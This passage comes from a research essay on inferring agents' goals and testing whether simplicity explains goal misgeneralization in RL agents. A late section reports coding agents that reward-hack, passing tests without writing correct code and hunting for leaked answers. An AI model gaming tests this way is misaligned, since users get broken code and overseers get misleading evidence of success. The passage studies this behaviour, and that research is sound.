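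The shortest reward, however, is zero everywhere. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, it makes any behavior optimal. An estimate therefore has to count how badly a goal predicts the actions as well as how long it is. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) scores candidate tasks by the "surprise" of the observed behavior, roughly the number of bits needed to encode it if the agent were pursuing that task. Adding the length ℓ(g) of the goal gives a total of

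ℓ(g) + Σ log₂ 1/π_g(a | s)

where π_g is the policy an agent with goal g would follow, including some allowance for mistakes.

In the five-cell example, one episode from each training state gives ten moves to the right. With no goal, each move is a coin flip, and the total is ten bits. In the coordinate language, "reach the right-hand end" totals about four bits and "reach the green square" about 76, so having no goal scores better than the intended goal. In the color language, the right-hand end totals about eight bits and the green square about four. More training episodes would eventually rule out having no goal, but only moves outside training could change the gap between the other two. If the agent makes mistakes 1 percent of the time, each step left toward a green square shifts the comparison by 6.6 bits against the right-hand end. Eleven such steps outweigh its 72-bit advantage in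 the coordinate language.

Many other rewards fit as well. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all of them, for agents that trade reward against randomness:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s)

Here γ discounts future reward, s′ is the next state, and ν can be any function of state and time that is zero at the end. Setting ν to zero everywhere leaves log π, which is the policy written as a reward. A fitted reward can therefore be as long as the policy or much shorter, depending on which member of the family the method returns.

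Researchers usually choose among candidate rewards by adding a preference for certain kinds. The 2025 paper favors rewards that are sparse or have a simple matrix structure. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses a prior that favors steps with no reward and no change in the state of the task. These are sensible ways to recover a usable reward, but if someone then reports that the agent's goal is simple, that simplicity comes partly from the added preference.

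Some recent methods produce rewards whose length is easy to count. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) recovers a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through a multi-stage task. The paper proves that a long enough record of an optimal policy identifies the machine only up to equivalence, so the relevant length is that of the shortest equivalent machine. *GRACE* (2025) has a language model write the reward as program code after seeing demonstrations. The code's length is an upper limit on the reward's complexity, and it reflects which kinds of task the language model most readily expresses in code.

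All these methods also have to assume how the agent turns a reward into actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to identify the right assumption.

### Agents and devices

A short fitted reward means little if a plain rule describes the behavior equally well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two kinds of description directly. A device is a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a goal combined with a planner. Let M_d be the average probability that devices give to the observed actions, weighted by each device's prior probability, and let M_g be the same for agents. With even odds beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

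P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the ideal version, a device or goal that takes ℓ bits to describe has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so the formula favors whichever kind of description is shorter and predicts well.

They tested a simpler version in a grid containing four colored balloons. Devices react only to the cell in front of them and their own last action, while agents try to reach one of the balloons. The table shows how many nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) are needed to encode each of several paths under the device and agent descriptions.

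| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving randomly for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favors an agent by about 940 to 1. The path that changes direction also favors an agent, but only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Without goal switching, the agent description of that path scores 92.1, which is worse than the device description. The four balloons also had equal prior weights, so these experiments tested whether a goal was present and did not measure the length of its description.

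Under the ideal prior, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an interpreter in bits, because one possible device is an interpreter that runs any agent. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that penalizes running time, which weakens this limit, but then the time agents spend planning goes unpenalized and almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of goals. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends on how large a penalty one chooses.

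The formula isn't evidence of how a network works internally either. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without any search but is much easier to describe by its goal than by its weights.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing. For each level of competence, they use the most random policy that achieves it. This policy, π_β, chooses actions with higher expected utility more often, and the number β sets how strongly. With k possible actions, the score is

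MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π Σ [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/k)]

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting π_β also does so 80 percent of the time, and it gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always moves away also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

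In the four training states of the five cells, scoring one move at a time gives both named policies 0.69 for each goal, the right-hand end and the green square. Averaged over all 20 states, each policy scores 0.69 for its own goal and zero for the other.

The measure indicates how strong the evidence for a goal is, not how complex the goal is. If the utility function U can be any function of the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by restricting which variables U can depend on, and mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

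Searching for the best-scoring goal can also identify the wrong goal. In a grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded region from one square to four and computed optimal policies. The score for the true goal fell, since reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of effort. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the policies always went to the nearest rewarded squares, as they would if only those squares were rewarded.

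Goal-directedness scores can also fail to distinguish an agent's ends from its means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. An agent that can light a lamp only by pressing a button will therefore never score higher for the lamp than for the button.

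In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) reintroduce simplicity by comparing how likely a policy is to arise from optimizing a random sparse reward, which is zero in most states, with how likely it is to arise from picking a policy at random. Sparsity is easy to compute, but it can't rank the two goals in the five cells because each rewards five of the 25 arrangements, counting those in which the agent is already on the square. Xu and Rivera also describe a definition by Vanessa Kosoy that uses the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function, which would require a search over all utility functions and universal machines.

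### Behavior in training does not fix the goal

None of these estimators can distinguish goals that lead to the same actions in every situation it has data on. Experiments outside training help, but an unexpected choice in a new situation could come from an unintended goal or from an intended goal with a mistaken world model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned the exact effect of each treatment on its usual patients. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper constructs two world models that agree on everything observed so far but lead the AI to choose different treatments for the new patients, even though its objective is the same in both. The paper also proves exactly when past behavior is enough to rule out a choice, which is more likely when the new situation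 was already common in training.

Repeated tests can narrow the possibilities. Brown and Young tested each of their maze agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Their single score per object gives a short description of an agent's preferences, and the accuracy of that description on pairs left out of the fit directly tests whether it is too short.

Success rates alone can hide an agent's preferences. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a 20-billion-parameter language model in mazes that contained a useless key. The model reached its target 98.9 percent of the time but picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability by comparing an agent's performance with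 what its measured abilities would allow. This method requires knowing the task in advance, so it can't identify an unknown goal.

Evidence from inside the network could show whether an agent's mistakes come from a bad map or a bad goal. In the maze experiments, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the maze from the language model's activations. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. But changing the activations altered the model's choices only when the researchers changed all layers at once, so they hadn't located a representation they could edit. Rajcic and Søgaard add that people using methods based on internal mechanisms have to decide where a goal begins and ends, just as people using behavioral methods do.

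### Checks for a credible measurement

1. The method should recover goals that researchers have built in. They could construct a planner with a known goal and a lookup table that behaves identically. Estimates of policy complexity should be the same for both, and an estimate of the goal that uses internal evidence should tell them apart.

2. The ranking should hold up under other reasonable compressors, students and goal languages. Researchers should choose these before they know which goal the agent learned, because someone who chooses afterward can make either goal the simpler one.

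3. Researchers should report which levels they sampled and include levels where the candidate goals disagree. A fitted goal should predict choices in levels that played no part in the fitting, and the agent's understanding of those levels needs a separate test.

4. Untrained networks and agents trained on other goals should go through the same procedure. If they get similar scores, the method is probably measuring the architecture or the levels.

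5. The margin of error has to be smaller than the difference of interest, which may be only a few bits when the comparison is between two goals.

6. If the method locates a goal inside the network, replacing it should send the agent after the new goal with its skills intact.

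## Do simplicity predictions match the proxy goals found in trained agents?

Researchers have trained many agents that pursue proxy goals, and several of the proxies look simpler than the intended goals. That is weak evidence by itself, because almost any proxy looks simple to someone who already knows that the agent learned it.

### What a fair test needs

In a fair test of a simplicity prediction, the rival goals earn equal reward in training. Otherwise the difference in reward, rather than simplicity, could explain which goal the agent learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this condition by defining training as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every training distribution.

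Researchers also have to rank the goals by complexity, using a stated measure, before they see which one the agent learns. And they need test situations where the goals would lead to different behavior, but which aren't so strange that the agent stops functioning.

Hardly any published case includes an advance ranking of the possible goals by simplicity. Researchers also built many of the environments to produce misgeneralization, so these cases show that it can happen but not how often.

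### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always beside the wall at the right end of the level, so reaching the coin, reaching the end wall and continuing to move right all earned the same reward. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it.

To test whether the agent was seeking the end wall or just moving right, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The critic, which predicts future reward, had learned a different proxy in the same training run. Its predictions were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them.

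That is hard to explain if training selects a single simple goal for the whole agent, but easier if each output tends toward its own simple function. Moving right is close to a constant action, while predicted reward has to rise as the agent approaches the place where it receives the reward.

"Move right" therefore fits a bias toward simple policies. Whether it is also the simpler goal depends on the language used to describe goals, since "reach the coin" is short in any language with a word for coins. Langosco and colleagues identified this proxy only after watching the agent.

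A small difference in reward was also enough to outweigh whatever favored the proxy. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2 percent of its reward. Yet agents trained this way became much better at going for the coin in the tests, and adding more such levels improved them further.

This correction is some evidence for a simplicity bias. Countless policies would fetch the coin in those training levels and do something else in new ones. The agents mostly learned the general rule, which is far simpler than nearly all of those policies. Such a bias can help explain both the proxy and its disappearance.

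### Corners and yellow lines

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents still went to the corner. "Go to the corner" is a slightly simpler policy than "go to the cheese", because it doesn't depend on the cheese's position, but both require finding a route through the maze.

The corner proxy persisted when training placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner, and it faded only once the region was quite large. An agent would behave this way if it gave up a little reward for a simpler policy, or if it learned to go to the corner early on and then gained little by changing.

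In another maze task, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. A natural explanation is that color is simpler than shape, since the agent receives colors directly as pixel values but has to work out shapes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation by training more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze. They first fixed a flaw in the original task, where shrinking the image for the agent hid lines about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green,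 many preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

This happens because the agent receives each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. The agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red numbers or only the green ones. If it uses the green ones, a green line looks much like the yellow line it trained on, and a red line doesn't.

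Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents against a plain black background and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents' choices between these two lines explained 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. In the original mazes, the background textures probably made one color channel more useful than the other.

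Simplicity may explain why many agents relied on one color channel instead of learning everything that distinguishes a yellow line. It can't explain which channel they used, because red and green are equally simple, yet the apparent preference for color over shape depended on the channel. Some seeds also produced very unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Researchers who train only one agent can mistake a chance result like this for a general bias.

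### Keys and chests

In a third kind of maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the tests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

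Here the simpler goal does not produce the simpler policy. "Open chests" is a shorter goal than "collect keys and open chests" because it mentions only one kind of object, and a planner could work out from it when a key is worth collecting. But heading for every key and every chest is a simpler policy than comparing the number of keys in hand with the number of chests left. The agent's behavior matches the simpler policy and the longer goal.

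The reward could also explain why the agent collects keys. As long as chests are plentiful, each key leads to one more rewarded chest, so the critic can learn to predict more reward as soon as the agent picks up a key. Training then reinforces the actor, which chooses the actions, for picking up the key itself. Langosco and colleagues likewise suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because keys come more often than rewards.

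*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which other researchers had trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge using a learned estimate of the reward. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but the learned estimate rewarded it for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely. Staying on a ladder is a simple goal, but it was also the behavior that training rewarded.

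### How many levels must separate the goals?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguished a proxy goal from the intended one. One task had cheese that was usually in a corner, another had cheese that was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of keys and chests.

Let α be the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and suppose an agent's total reward in a level is between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy but does perfectly on the other levels has an average reward at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within α of the best possible average can therefore produce such an agent. With standard training, agents pursued the proxy until α reached about 10 percent in the corner and key tasks and about 1 percent in the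 dish task.

These thresholds also depend on the length of training and the choice of levels, so they don't measure how strongly training prefers simple goals. In the dish task with α at 0.1 percent, agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy when standard training continued beyond 200 million steps.

Other training methods in the study select levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it earns much less than the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. In the corner task, all of these methods taught agents to go for the cheese when α was only 1 percent. They were less reliable with keys and chests, where one did worse than standard training because it estimated regret badly. The goals were the same under every method, so their simplicity can't explain the different outcomes.

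The dish task comes closest to a fair test of simplicity against salience, meaning how prominent something is in the agent's observations. The cheese and the dish play the same role apart from how the agent observes them, so neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the dish" is the simpler goal. Each observation is a set of grids of zeros and ones, one of which marks the position of the cheese. The researchers marked the dish on six identical grids in their main experiments and varied the number of dish grids in a separate experiment. With a single dish grid, standard training was fairly robust even when few levels separated the goals. Adding grids made the agents significantly more likely to pursue the dish.

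Six copies don't make the dish shorter to describe in words, but they can make it easier for a network to use. A neuron that needs a signal of strength 1 can get it from one grid with a weight of 1, or from six identical grids with weights of 1/6 each. The sum of the squared weights is 1 in the first case and 1/6 in the second. If all the weights start at zero, the signal from six grids also grows six times as fast, because every weight gets the same update. Weight norm would therefore have predicted the result, but the length of the goal's description would not.

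### Scoring the preferences of maze agents

Brown and Young provide the most detailed data on how agents generalize from one goal to another. Of the 108 agents in their main analysis, 12 trained on a single goal, one for each combination of three colors and four shapes. The other 96 trained on two goals in turn. The 276 test pairs included objects in a color and two shapes that the agents had never seen.

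Each object has a single score that works like a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in an average of 89.7 percent of held-out pairs across 298 agents. That total includes 190 agents whose training could also involve an object that earned no reward.

The preferences were also simple in structure. An agent's score for an object was roughly the sum of a value for its color and a value for its shape. Predictions based on ten such values per agent improved on uniform guessing by about 88 percent as much as predictions based on separate scores for all 24 objects.

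But the agents did not learn the simplest goal that would have worked. Each training maze in the main analysis contained only one object, so "go to any object" would have earned full reward without reference to color or shape. The agents typically ignored most objects other than the one they were trained on, so its features shaped what they pursued.

Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow line. If color is the simpler feature in both cases, simplicity predicts only one of the results. Brown and Young point to earlier evidence that convolutional networks classify images more by shape than by color.

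Even within Brown and Young's study, whether color or shape mattered more depended on the object. They fitted a table of how much training on one feature raises the value of another. If all values start at zero, the table implies that an agent trained on a red cross gives a blue cross 63 percent of the red cross's value and a red ring only 25 percent. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond gets 42 percent and a red ring 47 percent. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature. Black had one of the weakest, even though "black" is as short a description as "red". The maze walls were also black, which may have made that color a poor guide to the goal.

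### Why early goals persist

Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the values of the current goal's features only until the goal as a whole is valuable enough.

Suppose all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn, and a goal's features must add up to 1. The table shows what happens when an agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross.

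| Stage | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The red cross already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, so red and cross each gain only 0.25. The agent ends up valuing diamonds more than crosses, although its latest training was on a cross. An agent trained only on the red cross would value red and cross at 0.5 each. Brown and Young found the same pattern in real agents: features that appeared in both goals became stronger and kept new features from gaining much value.

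A goal that includes an unused preference for diamonds is longer than one without it. If training strongly favored short goals, the second stage should have removed that preference. However, the listed training settings don't include weight decay, which might have removed it.

The researchers measured how well several models predicted the agents' choices, where lower scores mean smaller errors. Their full model scored 0.151 and uniform guessing scored 0.368. A model that considered only the latest training goal scored 0.204, so earlier training also affected the agents' choices. A model that used both goals but ignored their order scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model, although order had a visible effect when the two goals shared a feature.

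These results support salience and training history as explanations, at least for this kind of agent. Brown and Young used a single architecture and one random seed per agent, so, unlike Ramanauskas and Şimşek, they could not separate the effects of a training sequence from chance in individual cases.

### Passing tests instead of writing correct code

The best-documented proxy in language-model agents is passing a program's tests without doing what the user asked. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

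*SpecBench* (2026) measures it by giving coding agents a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then check those features in combination. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Part of the gap could reflect limited ability, because making many features work together is hard even for an agent that is trying to follow the specification.

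*EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it examined most closely. On 145 clearly stated problems, the agents produced legitimate and correct solutions 77, 59 and 42 percent of the time. On nine ambiguous problems, each agent solved only one or two this way, and reward hacking was far more common. The remaining cases in both sets include honest failures. The goal "pass the tests" is equally short in both sets, so its length can't explain the difference.

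A pretrained model already has the concepts of both "pass the tests" and "write the program the user wants", and no one has measured which is easier to turn into a goal, although the first sounds simpler. It is also unclear which policy is simpler, because exploiting a test can require careful study of how it works.

We can make a firmer claim about the code the agent writes. If the tests are valid, every correct program passes them, so the shortest program that passes is never longer than the shortest correct program. The difference in length can grow as the specification gets longer, which would fit the *SpecBench* result. But this argument only covers the simplicity of the agent's output, so it doesn't show that the agent's goal is simple.

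Reward explains a proxy goal like passing tests more directly than simplicity does. If developers reward passing tests, a model that aims to pass them can get more reward than one that aims to write correct code, as in Mallen and Shlegeris's example, so this case is not a fair test of simplicity predictions.

Some of this behavior continues where it no longer works. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find an existing answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. If so, the shortcut would be a genuine proxy, but earlier rewards would explain it without reference to its simplicity.

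### When training overlooks a simpler policy

A controlled experiment shows how a language model's training history can prevent it from learning a simple policy. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labeled A and refuses if they are labeled B. Bob does the opposite. After this fine-tuning, the model chose each character about half the time.

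The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions with label A and fell from 40 percent to zero on the same questions with label B. Answering every question correctly, whatever its label, would have been a simpler policy and could have earned the same reward. The original model had followed that policy and scored 65 percent before fine-tuning removed the behavior.

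Barzdukas and colleagues also analyzed an idealized model that is a fixed set of policies, each with a weight that sets how often it acts. If two policies i and j both earn the maximum reward r*, and R̄ is the current average reward, then

d/dt ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R̄)

The more common of the two policies therefore grows relative to the other until the average reward reaches the maximum. Suppose a useless policy starts with a weight of 0.90 and two equally good ones start with 0.06 and 0.04. By the time the useless policy's weight has fallen to 0.01, the ratio between the good ones has risen from 1.5 to about 12. Bayesian updating would have kept it at 1.5.

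Simplicity could still matter if it made one policy more common initially, but in this experiment the researchers set the starting weights through the fine-tuning data. They don't expect natural failures to look much like their deliberately artificial examples.

### Comparing the cases

In the table, an asterisk marks a ranking that postdates the result. "Tie" means that the design makes the alternatives about equally simple.

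| Case | Simpler goal | Simpler policy | Observed result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Depends on the language* | Move right* | Moves right | Fits simple policies |
| Cheese in the corner | Depends on the language* | Go to the corner* | Goes to the corner | Fits simple policies, weakly |
| Yellow line: red or green channel | Tie* | Tie* | Varies with the seed | Chance and background |
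| Keys and chests | Open chests* | Take every key and chest* | Collects useless keys | Fits simple policies, not simple goals; reward also explains it |
| Cheese on a dish | Tie | Tie, except for the extra grids | More grids favor the dish | Salience |
| Colored shapes | Go to any object* | Go to any object* | Specific preferences, some from earlier training | Salience and history |
| Coding agents | Pass the tests* | Unclear | Pass visible tests, often fail hidden ones | Mostly reward |
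| Alice and Bob | Answer every question* | Answer every question* | Refuses under label B | History |

In this comparison, policy simplicity matches the results better than goal simplicity does, but most of the matches depend on simplicity rankings made after the results were known. In no case did ranking goals by description length in advance correctly predict which one the agent would pursue.

### An argument for simple goals

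Cases like CoinRun have also inspired an argument that agents usually adopt the simplest goal that succeeds in training. Like Wentworth's case for planners, it relies on simpler solutions leaving more parameters free. In a network with three parameters, a goal that fixes one of them leaves a surface of suitable settings, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, so training is more likely to reach the surface.

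This assumes that a goal with a short description leaves more of parameter space free. That need not be true, and Mingard's clause networks are a counterexample for functions. It also treats the simplicity of a goal and the simplicity of a policy as interchangeable, although a simple goal such as winning at chess can require a very complex policy.

The same problem affects one of the examples that supporters of the argument use. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields to protect itself. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Supporters say "collect apples" would have failed in training because the monsters would have caught the agent, so "collect apples and shields" was the simplest goal that worked. But an agent that plans can collect shields because they help it get apples. "Collect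 apples" fails only if a goal is a list of things to walk toward, and in that case the comparison is between policies rather than goals.

In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first it chopped trees no matter how few were left. Later it learned to chop only when more than six remained, and this order appeared across 256 runs. The more complex policy replaced the simpler one because it earned more reward. The agent's goal could have been to chop as many trees as possible the whole time.

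A more direct test would be to train hundreds of agents from different random seeds and count how often each goal appears. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did something close to this with two equally simple color channels, and found agents that relied on each. Repeating the experiment with two equally salient goals, one of which takes much longer to describe by a measure chosen in advance, would show whether description length makes a difference.
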